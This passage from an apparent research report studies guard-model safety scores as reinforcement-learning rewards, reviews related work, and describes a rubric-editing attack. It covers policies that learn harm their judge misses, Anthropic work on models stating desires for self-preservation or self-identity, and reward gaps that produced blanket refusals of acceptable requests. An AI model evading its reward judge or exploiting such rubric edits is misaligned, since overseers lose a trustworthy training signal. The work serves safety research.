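Lee and colleagues ask Jev whether the response meaningfully helps cause harm, and instruct it to ignore anything the response claims about its own safety. The two possible answers are "true", defined as containing harmful content, and "false", defined as not containing it. They matched the answer names to the definitions to avoid the errors that Sun and colleagues had found when the two conflict. They also used only one question per label, because decision models can give inconsistent probabilities for logically related questions.

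They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Most conditions had two runs, which differed only in the random seed. Before and during training, they put the judge through four stages of validation:

| Stage | What it checks | Result for Jev |
|---|---|---|
| S0, before training | Fixes the questions and finds the lowest confidence above which at least 95% of verdicts are correct | A confidence of 0.93 |
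| S1, on stored responses | Compares confident verdicts with human labels | 30 of 267 harmful responses passed, no harmless response flagged |
| S2, during training | Whether the amount of harm that the judge confidently passes rises or falls | With the reward 1 − p, a clear fall in 7 of 11 runs and an uncertain one in 4 |
| S3, late in training | Has people label a sample of responses | 13.3% harmful among 60 responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged |

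Confidence here is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the unsafe probability, so a response with p = 0.05 passes with a confidence of 0.95. Only the S0 rule was fixed in advance. The other criteria came from the same runs they assess, so nobody has tested them on new runs yet.

Under the study's re-validation rule, if the provider releases a new version of the judge, the builder repeats S1, checks that the old confidence threshold still meets the S0 rule, and repeats S2 on runs trained with the new version. A different judge has to go through all four stages. Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0 during the study, and the two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3% of verdicts, depending on the dataset. Rescoring all 4,324 stored items cost 14 cents.

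The rule keeps the old threshold as long as it still works. Choosing a new threshold for version 1.14.0 would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration items. A builder who refits everything after each edit to a harm policy runs the same risk of fitting noise.

The rule doesn't mention changes to the harm question. S0 sets the question, so a new wording should go through all four stages, like a new judge. Agreement of 98% between two wordings would not justify skipping S2, because GRPO learns from small differences in score as well as from verdicts.

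### What the models learned from Jev and WildGuard

HarmBench measures attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. AlpacaEval measures how often another model prefers the trained model's answers to the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality. The table shows both seeds at the end of training:

| Trained model | Reward on harmful prompts | HarmBench attack success | AlpacaEval win rate |
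|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None (original model) | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama | Jev, 1 − p | 4.0% and 15.3% | 22.7% and 34.1% |
| Llama | Jev, pass/fail | 16.3% and 16.7% | 27.5% and 33.9% |
| Llama | WildGuard, 1 − p | 4.0% and 6.3% | 40.3% and 45.2% |
| Llama | Jev, 1 − p, with a helpfulness score on other prompts | 1.7% and 3.3% | 59.4% and 53.2% |
| Qwen | None (original model) | 24.0% | 50% |
| Qwen | Jev, 1 − p | 5.3% and 4.7% | 16.8% and 19.7% |
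| Qwen | Jev, 1 − p, with a helpfulness score on other prompts | 2.7% and 11.7% | 44.1% and 46.5% |

Every reward in the table made the models safer, but the rewards without a helpfulness score made their answers worse. Adding the helpfulness score on harmless prompts reversed most of that decline for Qwen and more than reversed it for Llama. In the Qwen3Guard runs, a reward for safety alone also made the model less useful.

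Two runs that differ only in their seed often differ as much as runs with different rewards. With Jev's 1 − p reward, one Llama run ended with an attack success of 4.0% and the other with 15.3%, although they had the same judge, question and settings. The second run had been at 3.3% after 100 steps and 1.3% after 200, so the increase came in the last third of training. In a run rewarded by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, attack success fell from 73.0% at step 100 to 1.7% at step 200.

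Because of this variation, if two wordings of the harm question led to attack success rates of 4% and 15%, one run of each would not be enough to tell whether the wording was responsible. A test would need several seeds per wording and several checkpoints per run. This could still be inexpensive, at least for models of this size. Each run took about six hours on one graphics processor, and a run with Jev's 1 − p reward cost about two dollars in judge calls.

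Because HarmBench results fluctuate so much, the amount of passed harm gives a better comparison of the two reward forms. Lee and colleagues computed it from the responses that the models produced during training. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard-8B and gpt-oss-120b, served as references and had no influence on the reward. The passed-harm rate is the share of all responses to harmful prompts that a reference judge calls harmful and the reward judge confidently calls safe. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for Llama:

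| Reward | Reference: Qwen3Guard | Reference: gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, 1 − p | 1.48% → 0.54% and 1.74% → 1.30% | 0.70% → 0.44% and 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev, pass/fail | 2.41% → 3.93% and 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.42% → 1.98% and 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard, 1 − p | 0.27% → 0.21% and 0.16% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% and 1.18% → 1.54% |

With the same judge and question, passed harm fell when the reward was 1 − p and rose when it was pass/fail. The rise was statistically significant in both pass/fail runs when Qwen3Guard was the reference. It would not have been visible from HarmBench alone, where attack success still fell from 28.7% to about 16%. The difference is consistent with a pass/fail reward giving GRPO a sparse, oversized signal and fully rewarding responses just below the cut-off.

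With 1 − p as the reward, harmful responses became rarer, but Jev missed a larger share of those that remained. In the first Llama run, the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, while the number of such responses fell by more than half. The share rose because training reduced the harm that Jev missed more slowly than the harm it detected. The passed-harm rate shows that the model produced less undetected harm than before, though a builder who tracked only the share would conclude that the model was learning to evade Jev.

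A different judge might not cover these gaps. Llama Guard 3 rated as safe, with high confidence, 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev missed in the offline check. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about three responses.

The result for WildGuard depends on which reference model is used. Passed harm stayed flat when judged by Qwen3Guard, but rose in both runs when judged by gpt-oss-120b, significantly in one. No person labelled responses from these runs, so it is unclear which reference was right. The WildGuard rates also can't be compared directly with Jev's, because the confidence threshold was 0.99 for WildGuard and 0.93 for Jev.

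The WildGuard runs changed the judge and the harm definition together, so they can't show the effect of the definition alone. WildGuard received its own official prompt instead of the harm question written for Jev, and it also replaced Jev in scoring refusals. The prompt in the GPT-4o-mini runs repeated Jev's harm question almost word for word, with an added sentence stating that refusals are not harmful, but those runs also changed the judge and switched to a pass/fail reward.

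One result suggests that the effect of the reward form depends on the topic. Under the pass/fail reward, with Qwen3Guard as the reference, passed harm on medical and mental-health prompts rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs. On all other prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which was not significant. Jev's question doesn't mention bad medical advice, so it gives little guidance on many of the medical and mental-health prompts.

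Vague wording in the definition can't fully explain why harm seemed to move to where the definition was vague, because the question was the same under 1 − p, where total passed harm fell. Lee and colleagues also split the prompts by topic only after seeing the results, and health prompts showed no significant change according to gpt-oss-120b.

### What the human audit can settle

For the last stage, two people labelled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled Unsafe or Controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 13.3% of these 60 (95% interval 5.0 to 23.3%). Counting every such response as harm that Jev missed would therefore overstate the problem by a factor of about seven.

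The annotators themselves agreed poorly, with a Cohen's κ of 0.21. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Both annotators gave a verdict on 193 responses and disagreed on 29, so they agreed 85% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most of the sample was harmless and two people who both usually answer "harmless" will often agree by accident. A κ of 0.21 with 85% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement.

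The annotators disagreed most on the responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged. At least one annotator called 33.3% of them harmful, but the two never agreed that a confidently passed response was harmful. For these responses, the measured amount of missed harm depends heavily on whose label counts. When the two disagreed, the study used one designated annotator's label as the final one.

The audit's definition of harm also differed from the reward's. The annotators sorted hazards into categories using guidelines from MLCommons, an industry consortium, while Jev answered one broad question. In some of the "misses", Jev may have applied its question correctly while the annotators reached a different answer under their guidelines. A builder who audits a guard score should give the annotators the same harm policy as the guard model. If the annotators still disagree, the policy text probably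 doesn't settle those cases, and rewording it could easily change their scores.

### Rewards from written principles

Before these runs, *Constitutional AI* (2022) had already used a short text to steer training. Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm, by having a model compare responses using a list of written principles, the constitution. One stated motive was speed, since people would no longer have to label new data each time the objective changed. Guard-model rewards are attractive for the same reason, but this also makes it easy to change the objective by accident.

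Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, also from Anthropic, asked how much the content of the principles matters. They were concerned with subtle traits such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. Their method turned a principle into a reward in several steps:

1. A language model writes questions that test for a trait, and another model produces two responses to each question.
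2. A third model, the feedback model, reads the question, both responses and one principle, and chooses the better response. The probabilities it gives to options A and B become the label.
3. A preference model learns from these labels to give any response a score.
4. Reinforcement learning uses that score as the reward.

The principle therefore affects the reward only through the preference model, so changing the principle would require new labels and a new preference model, much as in Safe RLHF.

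Two of the preference models in this study were trained on the same questions and response pairs, with the same feedback model, and differed only in their principles. One set of principles targeted five specific traits. The other was only about which response was better for humanity, phrased in various ways. The specific principles worked somewhat better on the traits they named. For one of those traits, insistence on self-identity, preference models trained with the general principles preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The general principles were effective against the subtle traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. They worked better than the specific principles on ordinary harmful content, which neither set mentioned directly.

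This is good evidence that the text of the principles alone can change a learned reward. But the two sets of principles meant different things, so the result concerns a change of content. Kundu and colleagues also stopped at the preference model and did not use this matched pair for reinforcement learning.

Their reinforcement learning runs were less tightly controlled. Three models started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts for 500 steps, each with a different preference model. The two most comparable preference models had learned from the same number of human helpfulness judgements. One also learned from general-principle labels on questions about traits, while the other learned from labels that applied the principles of *Constitutional AI* to deliberately provocative prompts, so the labels differed in both prompts and principles.

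People who compared the resulting models found the general-principle model almost as helpful and harmless as the other. It was also much less likely to express problematic desires. When asked whether it had a right to self-identity, it typically said it did not, while the other model typically claimed "some basic rights to define a sense of self".

Kundu and colleagues write that they chose the exact statements of the general principles "somewhat arbitrarily" and did not try to optimise them. To guard against an unlucky phrasing, they wrote nine versions and drew one at random for each comparison, because earlier work had found that mixing principles made preference models more robust. This resembles drawing one wording at random for each GRPO group. They left averaging over all nine versions for each label to future work because of the compute required. They did not train a preference model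 on any single version, so it is unknown how much the results would differ between the nine.

*C3AI* (2025) varied the number of principles but kept their original wording. It fine-tuned the same Llama-based model twice on the same 11,230 conversations, once with all 58 principles from an Anthropic constitution and once with a selected 15. The study reports that models follow specific, negatively framed principles such as "Avoid harmful content" more easily than positive, abstract ones such as "Benefit humanity". Most harm policies are already specific and negatively framed.

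### Rewards from written rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards are the closest precedent for using guard scores as rewards. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argued that general principles leave the judge too much discretion over what counts as harmful. They broke the desired behaviour into small yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A general-purpose model received a prompt describing the relevant policies and output "yes" or "no". The score came from the probabilities of those two tokens, as with ShieldGemma.

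The total reward for a response was

R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_help is a helpfulness score, each φ is the probability of a statement or of a combination of statements, and each w is a fitted weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that ideal responses would score higher than flawed ones, and flawed ones higher than harmful ones. There were about 20 such terms for each type of request. If rewording one statement's prompt raised its probability by 0.1 and its weight was 2, the reward would change by 0.2, and combinations that include the statement would add to this. Refitting the weights after an edit could correct for a general shift but not for one that affected only some responses.

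The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand, checked the verdicts from each of these prompts against the labels, and repeatedly reworded the prompts to fix mistakes. With the final prompts, the largest grading model was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%, so good wording could not make up for a weak grading model. But the rewording happened before training. The published experiments vary the size of the grading model, the mix of prompts and the weights, and all of them use the final wording.

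People who rated the trained models without knowing which was which found a better balance with rules than with human safety labels:

| Training | Answers with disallowed content | Refusals of acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| With human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The raters were researchers on the team who knew the policies well, so their labels are consistent with the policies. But this also means the test measures compliance with OpenAI's rules, not with anyone else's idea of harm.

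In the same study, a gap in the written instructions for human annotators accidentally led to a model that refused too much. The instructions asked for varied responses but did not say how often these should include a refusal of an acceptable request. Only a third of the acceptable requests got a refusal as a bad example. The reward model therefore gave refusals nearly the same score as helpful answers, and the model trained on it refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. This safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. Mu and colleagues noticed the problem only after a full training run, and had to insert refusals by hand to get a usable baseline. Because these instructions were followed by people, a guard model might have responded differently to the same gap.

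OpenAI later also used written policies in deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about content policies when it answers unsafe prompts. It used this method for its reasoning models o1 and o3. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) builds on it. Each prompt belongs to a safety category that has a written specification of which answers are safe. Training uses the specification in both supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that follows. The reward penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and otherwise favours helpful ones, instead of checking whether the model correctly refused.

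When both training stages depend on the same policy text, rewording it can change both the examples the model learns to imitate and the scores its answers receive. To isolate the effect on the reward, an experiment would have to keep the text fixed in the first stage and change it only in the second.

### The nearest tests of wording

Two recent studies kept the text fixed and changed the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base five times on the same rubrics, each time with a different judge. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on health questions, and an existing fine-tuned version of the model scored 0.307, so the choice of judge determined whether training beat that version. *QUBRIC* (2026) made a similar comparison with three judges and got models of comparable quality. Neither study concerned safety, but together they suggest that changing the judge can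 sometimes change the trained model even when the text is identical.

Other work has varied the wording without training on the resulting scores. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) paraphrased the instructions of a general-purpose safety judge and found that scores under the two versions correlated more than moderately. That is reassuring for an evaluation that averages over many responses, but less so for a reward, which depends on how the responses to a single prompt rank. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a reward model that follows whatever principles a user writes, but leaves the effect of subtle changes in phrasing to future research.

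In the closest published experiment, *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how editing a judge's rubric affects models trained on the judge's choices. They had Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, choose the better of two responses under a standard rubric and under an edited one. They deliberately selected an edited rubric that kept the judge's accuracy on the test set a developer would use to approve the rubric, but made its choices worse on other data. They then trained models on the choices made under each rubric, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

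In one safety experiment, the edited rubric raised the judge's accuracy on the approval set from 67.4% to 69.1% but lowered it on the other data from 69.8% to 62.7%. A developer who looked only at the approval set would have preferred the edited rubric. People and language models also preferred it when they compared the texts of the two rubrics without knowing which was which.

The models trained under the edited rubric were still worse. DeepSeek-V3, another general-purpose model, compared the answers of two Llama-3-8B models, one trained under each rubric. If the rubrics had been equally good, each model should have won about half the time. The edited-rubric model won 41.7% of comparisons on the other data. When both training and testing used the approval set's type of data, it won only 33.7%, although the judge's accuracy there had risen. An edit can change many of the judge's choices without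 changing its accuracy, just as flips can leave the unsafe rate unchanged, and the model learns from every choice. In an example from the safety experiments, the edited rubric treated not engaging as the safest option, and the model trained under it refused harmless requests.

This shows that an edit to a judge's rubric can change a trained model even when the edit passes a normal quality check. It doesn't show how large an effect to expect from an innocent rewording of a harm policy, because the researchers searched for a damaging edit, the edit changed how the rubric weighed its criteria, and the judge compared pairs of responses instead of giving the probability that each was unsafe.

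More ordinary edits also changed the judge's accuracy. When Ding and colleagues revised the rubric only to improve its accuracy on the approval set, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the other data fell by 4.7 points in one safety experiment and rose by 2.4 in the other. They did not train models on those versions, which would have been a closer test of what happens when a builder revises a policy in good faith.

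They also had three different judges vote under the edited rubric. In the two safety experiments, the loss of accuracy shrank only from 27.9 to 25.7 points and from 7.1 to 7.0. The judges shared the rubric, so they made many of the same mistakes. Adding more guard models that use the same text is therefore unlikely to help a builder much if the harm policy is doubtful.
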